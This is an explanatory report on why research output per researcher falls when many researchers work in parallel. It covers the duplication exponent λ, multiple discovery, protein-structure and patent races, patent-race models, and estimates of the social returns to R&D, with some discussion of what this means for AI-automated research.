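# Duplication and diminishing returns among researchers working in parallel

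## What does it mean for researchers to step on each other's toes?

When two research teams work on the same problem at the same time and write the same paper, the second paper adds little. Economists call this kind of waste the stepping-on-toes effect, in which output per researcher falls when more researchers work at once on the same stock of knowledge. Doubling the number of researchers in a field still speeds up progress, but usually by less than a factor of two. The effect has been standard in economic growth theory since the 1990s. It now also matters to AI forecasters, because AI systems that do research could multiply the number of researchers far faster than universities and companies ever have.

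A car maker that doubles its factories, workers and steel can at least make twice as many of the same car, and a second car is worth about as much as the first. Research offers no such guarantee, because two copies of one blueprint are worth no more than one. Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, makes this point in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. The second copy adds no value because ideas are nonrival, which means that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, gives the examples of a method of encryption and the opening bars of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, which any number of people can use or play at once. So a discovery needs to be made only once, and repeating it adds almost nothing except some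 reassurance that the first team got it right.

### The knowledge production function

Growth economists describe research with an equation called the knowledge production function:

growth rate of A = θ · L^λ · A^(−β)

A is the current level of technology. For AI software, A can stand for how much useful work a given amount of hardware will do. L is the amount of research effort at one moment, such as the number of researchers. θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall scale. λ (lambda) is the duplication exponent, the percentage rise in the rate of progress from one per cent more simultaneous research effort. At λ = 1 nothing is lost to duplication, and lower values mean a larger loss. Ideas get harder to find as technology advances, and β (beta) describes how fast the effort needed for the next proportional improvement rises.

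Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, introduced λ when he modified Paul Romer's 1990 model. Romer's equation amounts to λ = 1 and β = 0, so doubling the number of researchers would permanently double the growth rate. Jones and Vollrath explain in *Introduction to Economic Growth* that the historical record rules this out, because research effort rose enormously over the past century while the American economy kept growing at about 1.8 per cent a year. That is strong evidence against β = 0. It is much less informative about λ, so economists have had to look elsewhere for evidence on it.

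The textbook instead writes the equation with the number of new ideas on the left and an exponent φ on A, where β = 1 − φ. This conversion shows that β can be positive even when old ideas don't make new ones harder to find. Jones and Vollrath take the case of φ = 0, so β = 1, in which a fixed group of researchers produces a hundred new ideas every year forever. Each year's hundred is a smaller share of the growing stock, so the growth rate falls towards zero.

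### What different values of λ imply

The table shows the factor by which the rate of progress rises when research effort rises and A has not yet changed.

| λ | Twice the research effort | A thousand times the research effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1,000 |
| 0.75 | 1.68 | about 178 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | about 32 |
| 0.4 | 1.32 | about 16 |
| 0.2 | 1.15 | about 4 |

The bottom row's value of 0.2 is about the average that Sequeira and Neves (2020) found when they pooled published estimates in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, so it is not an extreme case. For a doubling, the differences between the rows would be hard to notice in most data, but for a thousandfold increase the rows differ by a factor of 250.

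If λ is 0.5, quadrupling a field's staff only doubles its speed, so each researcher produces half as much as before. The last person to join adds even less, λ times the new average, or half of it here. Newcomers have little reason to notice their effect on others. Jones and Vollrath compare this to a crowded motorway, where each driver ignores the slight delay they cause others, but the delays add up to a traffic jam. *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Jones and Williams, 1999) models company research the same way. Each firm takes the average productivity of research as given when it decides how much to spend, and ignores that its own spending lowers that average for everyone.

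### Ten teams for a year, or one team for ten years

λ and β are easy to confuse because both make research look less productive as a field grows. Comparing two ways of using ten team-years of work shows the difference.

Suppose that a single team begins by improving a technology at a rate of 10 per cent a year, and that β = 1. After ten years the team has doubled A, and its growth rate has fallen to 5 per cent. This slowdown comes entirely from β, since a lone team has no one else's work to duplicate. Now suppose that ten teams start from the same point and work for one year. With λ = 1 they also double A, and they reach the harder ideas sooner. With λ = 0.5 they progress at 3.2 times the speed of one team instead of ten times, so A rises by 32 per cent in the year. They would need a little over three years to double it.

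A higher β slows progress equally in both arrangements. At β = 2, the lone team improves the technology by 73 per cent in ten years, and ten teams without duplication improve it by 73 per cent in one year. Only λ makes it matter whether people work in parallel or one after another. The two kinds of diminishing returns are usually hard to separate in real fields, because the number of researchers and the level of technology have tended to rise together for decades. To separate them, Trammell suggests giving AI agent populations of different sizes the same research problem for the same fixed period.

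### The ratio r

Long-run growth depends on λ and β through their ratio, r = λ/β, which is called the returns to research. For technology to grow at a steady rate, L^λ must rise as fast as A^β, which happens when technology grows at r times the growth rate of the research workforce. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, a workforce growing at 4 per cent a year sustains technical progress of 2 per cent a year, but λ = 0.2 and β = 0.4 give the same result. A long record of steady growth can therefore be used to estimate r without determining λ.

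The ratio r also matters if AI software does its own research. On fixed hardware, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so in the simplest model L rises in proportion to A. Replacing L with A turns the right-hand side of the equation into θ · A^(λ − β). If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, this grows as A grows and progress accelerates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes the same threshold in terms of doublings. Above it, each doubling of research effort yields more than one doubling of the effective computing power that supplies the next round of automated research. The paper likens efficiency gains to population growth because they add AI researchers.

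In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates which side of the threshold AI is on by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. It puts the doubling time of software efficiency at about six months and concludes that software has probably outpaced research effort, which points to an r above 1. Even if that is right, λ cannot be inferred from this comparison, and λ affects the first jump in progress whatever the value of r. If automation multiplied the research workforce a thousandfold before technology had time to improve, progress would speed up about 32 times at λ = 0.5 and about 4 times at λ = 0.2. In models of AI takeoff (the period of very fast progress that might follow such automation), a λ below 1 is called the parallelization penalty.

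### Scarce computers and weaker recruits

A shortage of computing power can look like a low λ. Machine-learning researchers need chips to run their experiments, and if a laboratory doubles its staff without buying more chips, each person has half as many. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) combines research compute and cognitive labour into one quantity, effective research effort, which doubles when both inputs double. If only labour doubles, the increase in effective research effort depends on how well thinking can substitute for experiments.

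Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) combines the two inputs in a similar way and gives each a weight. If the weights are equal, doubling the researchers on a fixed stock of chips multiplies effective effort by 1.41 even when λ is 1. The table gives the same figure for λ = 0.5, so it is impossible to tell which of the two caused it from the headcount and the rate of progress alone. If doubling the chips as well made progress double, computing power had been the constraint. If progress still fell short of doubling, some of the loss came from people working in parallel. Because hardware stays fixed in Forethought's scenario, its condition for acceleration uses λ times the weight on labour, divided by β, instead of λ/β.

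Something similar happens when a growing field hires less able researchers. Suppose a field doubles its headcount and the newcomers are half as productive as the existing researchers, for reasons unrelated to crowding. Effective effort rises by half. If λ is 1, progress also rises by half, but anyone who used headcount for L would calculate a λ of about 0.6. Measuring L in units of equal ability avoids this error. That is hard to do with people and somewhat easier with copies of one AI model.

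### Where the loss comes from

Even with effort correctly measured, λ lumps together several mechanisms:

- Repeated work: two or more groups reach the same result independently, which is known as multiple discovery.
- Races: rivals knowingly chase the same patent, prize or first publication.
- Coordination overhead: people lose time and information in dividing work, communicating and merging results.
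- Serial depth: some steps must wait for others, and extra workers cannot shorten the longest such chain.
- The falling value of one more attempt: if only the best of N equally promising tries counts, the hundredth beats all the earlier ones just once in a hundred times.

Jones and Williams use two inventions to illustrate the difference between repeated work and races. Two researchers who have never heard of each other may come up with the same improvement to inkjet printing, whereas companies racing to build a more powerful computer chip know they have competitors. A public register of who is working on what might have prevented the repeated work on printing, but it would do little about a race and would not shorten an experiment that takes six months to run.

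Not all parallel work is wasteful. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* argues that society usually does well to back several projects on any problem worth solving, because nobody knows in advance which will succeed. The paper attributes the problem to similarity between researchers and between their projects. When scientists of similar ability pursue similar projects, the projects tend to succeed or fail together, and duplicate successes should be expected even with few competitors. The loss from duplication therefore depends on how different the researchers are as well as how many there are.

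### Why λ need not stay the same

λ is an elasticity, a ratio of percentage changes, and an elasticity describes the range over which somebody measured it. The equation keeps λ constant because that makes the mathematics easy. There is no strong reason to think that research obliges.

In a simple model, a field has a hundred open problems of equal value, and each team picks one at random, without knowing what the others have picked, and always solves it. Ten teams will on average solve 9.6 different problems and twenty teams 18.2, so doubling the number of teams multiplies output by 1.90, which corresponds to a λ of 0.93. A hundred teams will solve 63 and two hundred will solve 87, so this doubling multiplies output by only 1.37, for a λ of 0.45. The teams behave the same way in both cases, so λ falls only because the field is more crowded.

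Serial depth produces a steeper decline in λ. If a tenth of a project must be done in sequence and the rest divides perfectly, λ is 0.86 when going from one worker to two, but only 0.06 when going from a hundred to two hundred. No number of workers can finish the project more than ten times faster than one worker could.

This makes the thousandfold column of the table much less reliable than the doubling column. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), global research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, and at that pace a thousandfold rise takes at least 140 years. The same paper estimates that AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive labour. A λ estimated from slow human growth may not apply to growth that fast. Taken literally, a constant λ above zero also implies that enough researchers could make technology advance at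 any speed. Trammell objects that no number of today's engineers, with today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes.

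## How often do researchers make the same discovery independently?

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed calculus separately, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at the theory of natural selection. Sociologists call such cases multiples, and they call a discovery made by only one person or group a singleton. If most discoveries are multiples, then much research effort goes into repetition, and λ must be low.

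### Lists of famous cases

Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. According to *Progression of the Inevitable*, the two Columbia University sociologists searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once the necessary knowledge exists and doesn't depend on any one inventor.

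Robert Merton, a later Columbia sociologist, assembled 264 cases and went further in 1961. He claimed that every discovery is in principle a multiple, so singletons, discoveries made only once, are "the residual cases, requiring special explanation" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). On this view, most singletons would have become multiples if other scientists pursuing the same discovery hadn't heard it had been made and stopped. Henry Cavendish's work gives this some support. Many of his discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again.

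In the late 1970s the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton found that the numbers of pairs, triples and larger groups in such lists fit a Poisson distribution, the pattern that appears when many people each have a small, independent chance of making a given discovery. If a potential discovery has x discoverers on average, the share with exactly k of them is e^(−x) · x^k / k!. At x = 1 there are three pairs for every triple, which is roughly the mix in the historical lists. An average of 1 also implies that 37 per cent of potential discoveries have no discoverer, 37 per cent have one and 26 per cent have several. Of the discoveries actually made, 42 per cent would therefore have more than one discoverer.

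The lists can't confirm that last figure. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, a review of the research, objects that collections of anecdotes show only that multiples are possible. Calculating a rate also requires the number of discoveries that had a single discoverer, which nobody compiled. Historians write mostly about famous discoveries, which probably attracted more competitors than ordinary ones. The lists also define "the same invention" loosely. Ogburn and Thomas mention five men, each with admirers who called him the sole inventor of the steamboat, but the five may not have had the same idea.

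### Surveys and protein structures

In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academic mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists about whether another scientist had ever published their result first. He reported in *Competition in Science* (1974) that this had happened to more than 60 per cent of them at least once, and that about a third worried about it in their current work. Only 1.2 per cent said it had already happened to their current project. Clancy assumes that people were on average halfway through their projects, so he doubles this to estimate a risk of about 2.5 per cent per project. That estimate is compatible with the lifetime figure, because a scientist who faces a 2.5 per cent risk on each of forty projects has a 64 per cent chance of being beaten to publication at least once.

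Records from structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, are a better basis for such a count than memory. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used the Protein Data Bank, an archive to which scientists must upload a structure before most journals will publish it. The archive keeps each upload secret until publication, usually two to six months later. If two teams upload the same protein before either structure becomes public, neither can have copied the other's finished result. Hill and Stein call this a race, which the team whose structure becomes public first wins. They treat two proteins as the same if their amino-acid sequences are at least 50 per cent alike.

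In one such race, a team at the University of California, Irvine, uploaded the structure of an enzyme bound to its partner protein on 27 March 2013. A team at Leiden University uploaded its version a week later. Irvine's structure became public in June and its paper appeared in *Science*, while Leiden's paper appeared in the less prestigious *Journal of Molecular Biology*. The Leiden team wrote that the position of the two proteins was "essentially identical" in both structures.

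From 1999 to 2017, 1,611 races involved 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5 per cent. The losers made up 2.5 per cent of all projects, the same as Clancy's figure from Hagstrom's survey. Both numbers probably understate duplication, because many uploads concern proteins close to one that somebody had already solved and so could not have been first. The archive contains about 30,000 groups of similar proteins. If each group counts as one discovery, roughly 5 per cent of discoveries had a rival close behind.

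The main count also leaves out teams that lost before they uploaded anything. Where Hill and Stein could date the experiments, they found 1,778 of these early losers and 979 late ones, so the true number of losing teams may be nearly three times as high. Neither figure includes teams that gave up without uploading a structure. The early losers did save some of their work, though. They took 1.4 years longer than the late losers, more often added further structures to the paper and wrote more about what the protein does. Some used the winner's structure to help solve their own.

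Scientists overestimate how much they lose by publishing second. The second paper gets 21 per cent fewer citations than the first, or 44 per cent of the pair's total. In a survey of 822 structural biologists, respondents guessed a penalty of 59 per cent. They also put the risk of being scooped between submission and publication at 27 per cent, when it was about 3 per cent. (In a companion paper, Hill and Stein find that competition to be first makes scientists rush.) If the second team gets nearly half the credit for a structure that has already been published, the reward for joining a race is much larger than the benefit to science of one more entrant.

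Other fields have rates similar to or lower than those in structural biology. Structural biology may not be typical, because a protein has one correct structure, whereas two economists who study the minimum wage can use different data and methods and both learn something new. Clancy describes a study in which Painter and colleagues looked for technical terms that were new to evolutionary medicine and remained in use. In 5.6 per cent of cases, more than one paper introduced the term in the same year, although some of these papers may have shared an author. Clancy thinks 2 to 3 per cent is a plausible rate for independent discovery there too.

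### Patents

Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else applied earlier. When two applicants claimed substantially the same invention, the patent office opened an interference, a proceeding to decide who invented it first. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares these with about 6.3 million successful applications and gets a rate of 0.02 per cent, a hundredth of the rate in science.

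Interferences are a poor measure of how often inventors repeat each other, because a case arises only if both inventors apply and the patent office notices the overlap. An inventor who hears about a rival may never file. Clancy therefore also estimates the rate from applications that examiners rejected because the invention already existed. In one large sample, about 14 per cent of patents led examiners to reject someone else's application within roughly a decade. Many applicants overcame the rejection by narrowing their claims. After allowing for this, Clancy estimates that inventors independently reinvent at most about 8 per cent of patented inventions within ten years. That figure may still include people who knew of the original and did not make their own version different enough.

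Publishing patent applications sooner seems to prevent only a small part of this duplication. When the American patent office began to publish applications after 18 months, instead of when it granted the patent, applications that conflicted with a pending one fell by 5 to 15 per cent.

The legal scholar Mark Lemley reached a very different conclusion about patents in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012). He reviewed the histories of famous inventions, found that several people had usually reached them at nearly the same time, and argued that this undermines the usual justification for rewarding a single inventor. John Howells and Ron Katznelson disputed his reading of the history. Even if Lemley is right about every invention he covers, he and Clancy could both be correct, because famous inventions are weak evidence about the average patent.

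There is good evidence that important ideas attract more duplication. In Hill and Stein's data, papers on proteins that were the subject of a race received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for other papers. The most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Patent examiners also cite valuable patents more often than less valuable ones when they reject later applications for lack of novelty.

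### A model of random choice

A simple model converts these rates into values of λ. It extends the earlier example, in which each team solves one of a hundred open problems at random, to N researchers and M equally good ideas. A single researcher misses any given idea with probability 1 − 1/M. All N of them miss it with probability (1 − 1/M)^N, which is close to e^(−N/M) when M is large. If x = N/M is the number of researchers per idea, the expected number of distinct ideas that they find is about

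D = M(1 − e^(−x))

With M fixed, the duplication exponent for D is

λ = x · e^(−x) / (1 − e^(−x)) = x / (e^x − 1)

| Researchers per idea (x) | Share of ideas found | Share of found ideas that are multiples | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 2.5% | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 5% | 0.95 |
| 1 | 63% | 42% | 0.58 |
| 3 | 95% | 84% | 0.16 |

The λ of 0.45 in the earlier example is lower than the 0.58 that applies at exactly one team per problem because it is an average over the doubling from one team to two.

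In every row, λ and the share of multiples add up to 1, because λ equals the share of discoveries that are singletons. Removing one researcher loses a discovery only if nobody else made it. The formulas agree: the model predicts that M · x · e^(−x) ideas will have exactly one finder, and dividing this by D gives the formula for λ. The result also holds when some ideas are more popular than others, as long as newcomers divide among the ideas in the same proportions as before.

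If multiples make up 2 to 5 per cent of discoveries, as in the surveys and the protein data, λ would be between 0.95 and 0.98. If the true rate for proteins is three times as high, because of the early losers, λ would still be about 0.85. About 80 per cent of all discoveries would have to be multiples for λ to equal 0.2, the average that Sequeira and Neves found in economic estimates. The measured rates are all far lower. Either the economic estimates are too low, or most of the loss comes from something other than exact repetition.

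### What the model leaves out

The model counts all discoveries equally, but some are worth more than others. Suppose a hundred researchers choose among a hundred ideas, ten of which are worth ten times as much as the others. Half of the researchers work on those ten, and newcomers split the same way. They find about 48 ideas, of which 60 per cent are singletons. But if we measure output by value, λ is only 0.23, because nearly every valuable idea already has several people working on it. A field could therefore have a moderate rate of multiples and still gain little from more researchers. The effect seems milder in structural biology, where weighting each protein by its citations raises the share of multiples by only about half.

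Researchers also quit when they hear that somebody else has succeeded, so several teams may have worked on a discovery credited to only one. In that case, the share of singletons overstates λ. Failure, by contrast, raises λ. If each attempt succeeds with an independent probability p, then p · x replaces x in the formula. With one researcher per idea and a success rate of 10 per cent, λ is 0.95 instead of 0.58, because when one researcher solves a problem, any others working on it will usually have failed.

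Real scientists also consider what others are working on when they choose a problem. The early crystallographers, a small community, had an informal rule against starting on a protein they knew somebody else was working on. If everybody could see and respect such claims, λ would stay at 1 until the field ran out of unclaimed ideas. The rule broke down as the field grew and became more competitive. Secrecy makes duplication even harder to avoid, so competing AI companies may reinvent each other's techniques.

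The model also assumes a fixed set of ideas that everyone can see, so two groups that lost contact would keep making the same discoveries. The First World War provides a test, because it cut most contact between scientists on the two sides. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, whose work Clancy reviews, found that citations to papers from the other side fell by 85 per cent and that the two groups' topics grew less similar each year of the war. Soviet and American mathematics also diverged during the Cold War. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck for twenty years on a problem that nobody he asked in America could solve when he learned that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on such problems. What researchers discover changes what they look for next, so isolated groups may duplicate each other's work less than the model predicts.

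### The value of repetition

Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, argues that it is a mistake to treat a second discovery as worthless, as this report has done so far, and that funders who try to eliminate "wasteful duplication" may eliminate discoveries too. We see the scientists who solved a problem but rarely know how many others tried and failed. If a funder supports only one team because two succeeded last time, the next problem may go unsolved. Merton accepts that duplication can be wasteful on routine problems, which anyone who works on them seriously will solve. His argument concerns basic problems, where success is uncertain and much later work depends on the answer.

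He adds that publishing a discovery doesn't guarantee anybody will notice it. Two independent reports are more likely to get attention than one, and they help confirm the result, although scientists have sometimes made the same error independently.

A second independent finding has some value as confirmation. If it is worth a quarter as much as the first in the model, and any further ones are worth nothing, λ rises from 0.58 to 0.66 at one researcher per idea and from 0.16 to 0.23 at three. λ still falls steeply as the field becomes more crowded. Merton looked for an optimum amount of redundancy, beyond which another researcher barely improves the chance of success.

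The case for redundancy as insurance is stronger, but current duplication provides that insurance unevenly. Clancy calculates that if the chance of somebody else publishing an idea is 2 to 3 per cent a year, there is a 54 to 67 per cent chance that nobody else will publish it within twenty years. For an important idea with a 10 per cent annual chance, the figure is only 12 per cent. The ideas most at risk are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are working on them. A funder who wanted insurance would do better to add a second team to one of these ideas than a tenth team to a popular protein.

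## Does competition for a patent or prize lead to wasteful duplication?

A drug company may know that eight rivals are working on the same treatment and still expect to profit by joining them. If it gets the patent, it keeps the whole reward, even though a rival would otherwise have earned most of it. Exact duplication seems to be uncommon in most fields, but firms in a patent race knowingly duplicate each other's work. Economists have modelled these races since the late 1970s to compare how many firms will enter with how many should.

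### A race with nine firms

Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) treats a patent race as a kind of lottery. Each firm pays for its research at the start, which gives it a constant chance per year of making the discovery. The first firm to succeed wins the prize and the others get nothing.

Suppose the prize V is 100 (in millions of dollars, say), and that this is also exactly what the discovery is worth to society. It costs a firm 10 to enter, each firm succeeds at a rate of 0.1 a year, and everyone discounts future money at 5 per cent a year. If N firms enter, each firm's chance of winning is worth, in today's money,

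0.1V / (0.05 + 0.1N)

Entry pays as long as this is at least 10. With nine firms it is 10.5, and a tenth firm would lower it to 9.5, so nine firms enter.

| Firms | Average wait for the discovery | Value of the discovery today | Total cost | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 66.7 | 10 | 56.7 |
| 2 | 5 years | 80.0 | 20 | 60.0 |
| 3 | 3.3 years | 85.7 | 30 | 55.7 |
| 5 | 2 years | 90.9 | 50 | 40.9 |
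| 9 | 1.1 years | 94.7 | 90 | 4.7 |

Society does best with two firms. With nine, the discovery comes about four years sooner, but finding it costs nearly as much as it is worth.

The third firm pays 10 for a chance worth 28.6, so entering is profitable. But its entry raises the value of the discovery to society by only 5.7, less than the 10 it spends, because the discovery would have come fairly soon anyway. The remaining 22.9 comes from the two firms already in the race, whose chances of winning shrink. Each entrant ignores this loss to its rivals, which economists call business stealing.

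Loury's model also lets firms choose how much to spend. Each firm spends less as the number of rivals grows, but the discovery still arrives sooner. Even if the number of firms is fixed, each spends more than would be best for all of them together. If research has economies of scale at first, firms keep entering until no profit is left, and each is then too small to work efficiently.

### What a race does to λ

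Whether a race lowers λ depends on when the firms pay. Suppose the firms in the example begin a new race after every discovery. Doubling the number of firms doubles the rate of discovery, but it also doubles the cost of each discovery, because every firm pays to enter each race. Annual spending therefore quadruples while progress doubles, which gives a λ of 0.5 if L stands for spending.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, assume that firms keep spending until one of them wins. Each firm then spends more when it has more rivals, which reverses one of Loury's results. If this were the firms' only spending, and each still had a 0.1 chance of success per year, doubling their number would double both annual spending and progress, so λ would be 1. The losers would waste nothing by stopping, since in these models a firm that has searched for five years is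 no closer to success than one that started yesterday. Real research usually falls somewhere between the two models. A company that abandons a half-finished drug loses most of what it spent, though it may apply some of what it learned to other projects.

Races can also spread money too thinly. In *Industrial Structure and the Nature of Innovative Activity* (1980), Dasgupta and Stiglitz consider firms that each look for their own way to reduce the cost of making a product. Together the firms may spend more than is best for society, yet reduce the cost by less than a single well-funded project would.

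### Benefits the winner doesn't receive

The example assumed that the prize equals the value of the discovery to society, but inventors usually receive much less than that. Customers often pay less for a new product than it is worth to them. Other companies learn from the invention and build on it, which economists call a knowledge spillover. Both effects lead companies to do too little research, which counteracts the excess research caused by business stealing.

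If the discovery in the example were worth 400 to society but the prize stayed at 100, the best number of firms would rise from two to four, but nine would still enter. Value minus cost would be 289 with nine firms and 316 with four, a loss of 8 per cent instead of more than 90 per cent. The ninth firm would justify its cost only if the discovery were worth about 16 times the prize.

Some kinds of competition don't reward business stealing. Sah and Stiglitz, in *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, show that the market can do too little research however many firms there are. They assume that any successful firm may sell the product and that two successful firms would undercut each other until neither made a profit. An extra research project is then profitable only if every other project fails, which is also the only case in which society needs it. Firms still ignore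 the benefit to customers, so they run too few projects. The waste in Loury's race therefore depends on the rule that the winner takes everything, even if a rival is only a week behind.

### How Jones and Williams weigh the two forces

We can't tell from theory alone which force is larger, so Jones and Williams (1998), in *Measuring the Social Return to R&D*, ask what society would gain from a little more research. They imagine taking one dollar from consumption and spending it on research this year, then cutting research next year by just enough to return knowledge to its original path. The extra consumption next year is the social return. They compare this to buying an asset, collecting a dividend and selling the asset.

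For an economy that grows steadily, their formula simplifies to

social return = λ · g/s + (1 − λ) · y

Here g is the productivity growth that comes from research, s is the share of output spent on research and y is the growth rate of output. Suppose research takes 2.5 per cent of output and raises productivity by 1 per cent a year, while output grows by 3 per cent a year. The social return is then 40 per cent at λ = 1, 21.5 per cent at λ = 0.5 and 10.4 per cent at λ = 0.2. If other investments return 7 per cent, the figure Jones and Williams use for capital, more research would be worthwhile at any λ above about 0.11.

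This depends on how much growth research causes. If research accounts for only half of that 1 per cent, the return at λ = 0.2 falls to 6.4 per cent and the economy does slightly too much research. So duplication could make research excessive only if λ is very low and research contributes less to growth than people usually assume.

Jones and Williams avoid choosing a value for λ by using studies that compare productivity growth across industries that spend different shares of their output on research. If duplication wastes some of that spending, productivity grows less, so the estimated return already reflects the waste. In their 1997 working paper, the estimated returns average about 28 per cent for research within an industry, and nearly 100 per cent when they include the gains to other industries that use its products. Jones and Williams show that these estimates are a lower bound, even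 though the older studies that produced them ignored duplication and creative destruction (the replacement of old ideas by new ones).

They take a cautious return of 30 per cent and compare it with the 7 per cent return on capital. The return falls roughly in proportion as research spending rises, so the best level of spending is at least 30/7, or more than four, times the actual level. The published version gives a more cautious range of at least two to four times.

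In *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, Jones and Williams instead model firms' decisions directly, including duplication, creative destruction, knowledge spillovers and benefits to customers that firms don't capture. In this model too, the market usually does too little research. The exceptions require both strong duplication and a high interest rate, which makes the future benefits of research count for less.

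### Evidence from companies

The industry comparisons may overstate the effect of research. When a field becomes promising, companies spend more on research there and their productivity also rises, but some of that rise may have come from the new opportunity anyway. The comparisons also can't separate knowledge spillovers from business stealing, because a company in the same industry may be both a source of ideas and a rival.

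Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separate the two effects by measuring how closely companies match in the fields they patent in and, separately, in the industries they sell in. IBM, Apple, Intel and Motorola had similar patents during the period studied, but only IBM and Apple competed in personal computers, and only Intel and Motorola competed in chips. Research at Intel could therefore help Apple without taking any of its customers.

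For each of about 700 American companies between 1981 and 2001, the three economists added up other companies' research, once weighted by how close they were in technology and once by how close they were in the market. They then looked at how each total affected the company's stock-market value, patents, productivity and own research spending. If spillovers matter, research by companies with similar technology should raise a company's value, patents and productivity. Research by market rivals should lower its value without directly changing its productivity. To separate these effects from those of a field being promising, the economists used changes in state and federal tax credits, which make research cheaper for some companies than for others for reasons unrelated to new scientific opportunities.

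They found both effects, but the spillovers were much larger. An extra dollar of research returned 55 per cent a year to society and 21 per cent to the company that spent it. Sales taken from rivals count only in the company's return, because the rivals lose what the company gains.

Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, extended the data to 2015 and to 1,985 companies. They estimated a social return of 58 per cent and a private return of 14 per cent. Spillovers rose temporarily during the digital boom of 1995 to 2004, but by 2015 they were about as large as in the mid-1980s.

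These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that most research resembles the nine-firm race. In that race, the ninth firm earns 10.5 and adds 0.6 to social value, or 2.5 if the discovery is worth 400. Its private return is therefore at least four times its social return, whereas in the company data the social return is two and a half to four times the private return.

The exact numbers are less certain than the direction of the result. A 2010 draft by Bloom and colleagues, which covered the same years, put social returns at 38 per cent and private returns at 20 per cent. The gap between them nearly doubled in the published paper. The draft also examined computers, pharmaceuticals and telecommunications separately, and found spillovers in all three, business stealing in two, and large differences in returns between them. An average across all companies could therefore hide some industries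 where racing dominates. The samples also include only listed companies that hold patents, which leaves out start-ups and universities.

None of this means that λ is close to 1. In the data, more research by one company increases the patents and productivity of others with similar technology, whereas it should reduce them if the companies mostly used up each other's ideas. But this is a net effect. A company may lose one invention to another and still learn enough from that company's other work to make two more.

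### Do companies actually race?

The race models assume that companies watch their rivals and adjust their spending in response. Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson tested this for drug discovery in *Racing to Invest?* (1994), using internal records from ten large pharmaceutical companies. Unlike published accounts, these records listed spending by research programme, so Cockburn and Henderson could compare what different companies spent on the same kind of disease.

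After allowing for scientific and market changes that affected every company, Cockburn and Henderson found only a weak connection between one company's spending on a programme and its rivals' spending. Success at one company also tended to go with success at others. In a simple race, one company's success would make success at others less likely, because each win leaves less for everyone else. Cockburn and Henderson interpreted this pattern as a sign that companies learned from each other's research.

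This is good evidence against the idea that drug companies mainly react to each other, but weaker evidence against duplication. If a new finding about heart disease leads ten companies to start similar programmes, they may repeat much of each other's work even if none of them is reacting to the others. Removing the prize for being first wouldn't help much in that case, but sharing research plans might.

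Across industries, Lucking and colleagues found somewhat stronger evidence than the original study that companies spend more on research when their market rivals do, as Lee and Wilde's model predicts. But this doesn't show that the companies are pursuing the same invention, since a car maker could respond to a rival's better battery by designing a better engine.

### Rushed work

Competition can waste research effort even when there is only one winner and nobody repeats an experiment. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein, whose count of races to solve protein structures appeared earlier, study how the fear of losing affects the quality of the work. Spending another month on a project improves it but also gives rivals another month to publish first. The most promising projects attract the most competitors, so scientists have the strongest reason to rush them.

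The Protein Data Bank makes it possible to test this because it records objective measures of each structure's accuracy. Hill and Stein estimated how important each protein looked before anyone had solved its structure. The more promising proteins attracted more competition, and scientists solved their structures faster and less accurately.

Promising proteins might simply be harder to solve, so Hill and Stein also looked at structural-genomics groups, which are large projects that aim to solve many structures and whose scientists have less to gain from publishing first. If difficulty explained the low quality, these groups should have done equally badly on the promising proteins. Instead, the quality of their structures fell much less as the proteins became more promising, which suggests that competition is the main cause.

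Rushing can make a race more wasteful than it appears from a count of the teams that finish within months of each other, because somebody has to redo the work if other scientists later need a more accurate structure. But an early, rough answer can still be useful, and for some purposes it may be more useful than a precise one a year later.

### Duplication in research that is still too small

Most of this evidence suggests that companies duplicate some work and that society would still benefit from more research. Both can be true because a low λ means only that an extra researcher adds less than the average one, and that may still be enough to justify the cost. At λ = 0.5, if the average researcher produces benefits worth ten times their cost, an extra one produces benefits worth five times theirs.

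Averages that high are plausible. Jones and Summers (Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University, not Charles Jones) estimate that even under conservative assumptions, the social benefits of innovation are many times the cost. Such averages already count spending on duplicated and failed projects as part of the cost, so duplication is no reason to think they are too high. But they are weak evidence of the return on the next dollar spent, for which the company studies are better. Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026), a review of the evidence, also finds little consensus among economists on the size of the benefits.

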